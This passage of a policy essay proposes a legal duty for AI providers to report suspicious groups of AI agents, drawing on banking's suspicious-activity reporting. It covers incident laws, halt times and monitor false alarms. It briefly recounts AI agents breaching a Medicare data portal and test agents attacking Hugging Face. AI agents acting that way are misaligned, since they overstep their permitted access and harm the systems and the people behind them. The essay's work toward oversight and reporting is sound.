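No agency has a general right to receive reports about suspicious groups of AI agents. The closest laws cover incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Neither law requires a company to report a group of agents merely because the group looks capable of harm, or makes anyone responsible for combining suspicions from several companies.

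Disclosure can take months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". During those months the government could not check for itself what the agent had reached or warn other agencies with similar portals.

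OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face. At the average messaging rate of that incident, a group of agents would send about six messages in 35 seconds and 420,000 in the 30 days that an American bank has to file a report.

The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so they don't include the time needed to notice the group and decide to stop it. In the July incident, a halt within a few hours of the first message would have prevented about 98% of the traffic. A company like OpenAI therefore has the technical power to act in time, if someone there is watching and is willing to interrupt the work. That power doesn't extend to agents that run on other companies' systems or on private computers.

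A company also has reasons to hesitate. Stopping a job wastes computing time and may delay a product, and telling the government invites bad publicity. Much the same incentives led TD to save money on monitoring, and a voluntary system relies on companies to resist them.

### What a reporting duty would have to specify

A law on agent clusters would have to settle at least five points that banking law also had to settle.

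| Point | American banks | A possible rule for AI providers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | suspicion of crime | contact between agents that should be isolated, or success in a test of a harmful task |
| Recipient | FinCEN | an agency that can test agents and order a halt |
| Deadline | usually 30 days | hours for a first notice, days for a full report |
| Honest error | the customer cannot sue over a report | the same protection, and no fine for an isolated miss |
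| Feedback | little | the result of the agency's own test |

The trigger for a report should be narrower than suspicion. A vague standard makes sense for banks because launderers study the rules, but it also encourages unnecessary reports. The false-alarm figures given earlier suggest that a monitor of agents would already raise thousands of alerts for each true case. Providers could also grade their suspicion, which would remove the yes-or-no restriction that causes the harm in Takáts's model. An inspector would have to check samples of the grades, since the Italian banks' own grades changed more than the official grades did.

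FinCEN mostly passes information to others, who may act months later. An agency for AI agents would need its own technical staff, because the police could not quickly judge whether seven agents together can break into a network. It would also have to receive reports from every large provider, since each may see only part of a group. National agencies would need an agreement to share reports on groups that cross borders, as financial intelligence units have.

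A provider that has to file within hours will know little about a group of agents, so many first notices will be mistaken. Two deadlines would help. The provider could pause the group and send a brief notice at once, then explain or withdraw the notice a few days later. The law should make withdrawal easy, or providers will defend weak first guesses to avoid embarrassment.

Protection for honest mistakes has to cover pausing agents as well as reporting them. A provider that pauses a hospital's scheduling agents on reasonable grounds may be sued for damages, and fear of such suits would discourage it from acting. But full immunity would leave the hospital to bear the whole loss. A public fund could compensate the agents' owners for mistaken pauses, so that neither they nor the provider would bear too much of the loss.

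The protection should not extend to a provider that leaves most of its traffic unmonitored or hides an incident. Fines for those failures would punish behaviour like TD's without giving careful providers a reason to report every busy team of agents. Employees who expose such failures, as Wilkinson did at Danske, would also need protection.

Owners should be able to learn why their agents stopped. According to Morrison Foerster, American regulators clarified in September 2026 that a bank may not reveal a suspicious activity report but may discuss the underlying facts with the customer. For example, the bank may ask about the source of funds or explain that it has restricted an account because it suspects fraud. A provider could likewise tell an owner which messages caused concern without revealing the monitor's thresholds.

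Banks have asked for more feedback for years. The Wolfsberg Group calls direct feedback from the authorities the best indicator of a report's usefulness, and without it banks count reports instead. An agency that receives reports about AI agents could give feedback sooner, because it would not have to wait for a trial. It could give the reported group of agents the sealed test described earlier and tell the provider the result within days. Each result would also provide a confirmed example of a dangerous or harmless group, and detectors of agent groups now lack such labelled examples.
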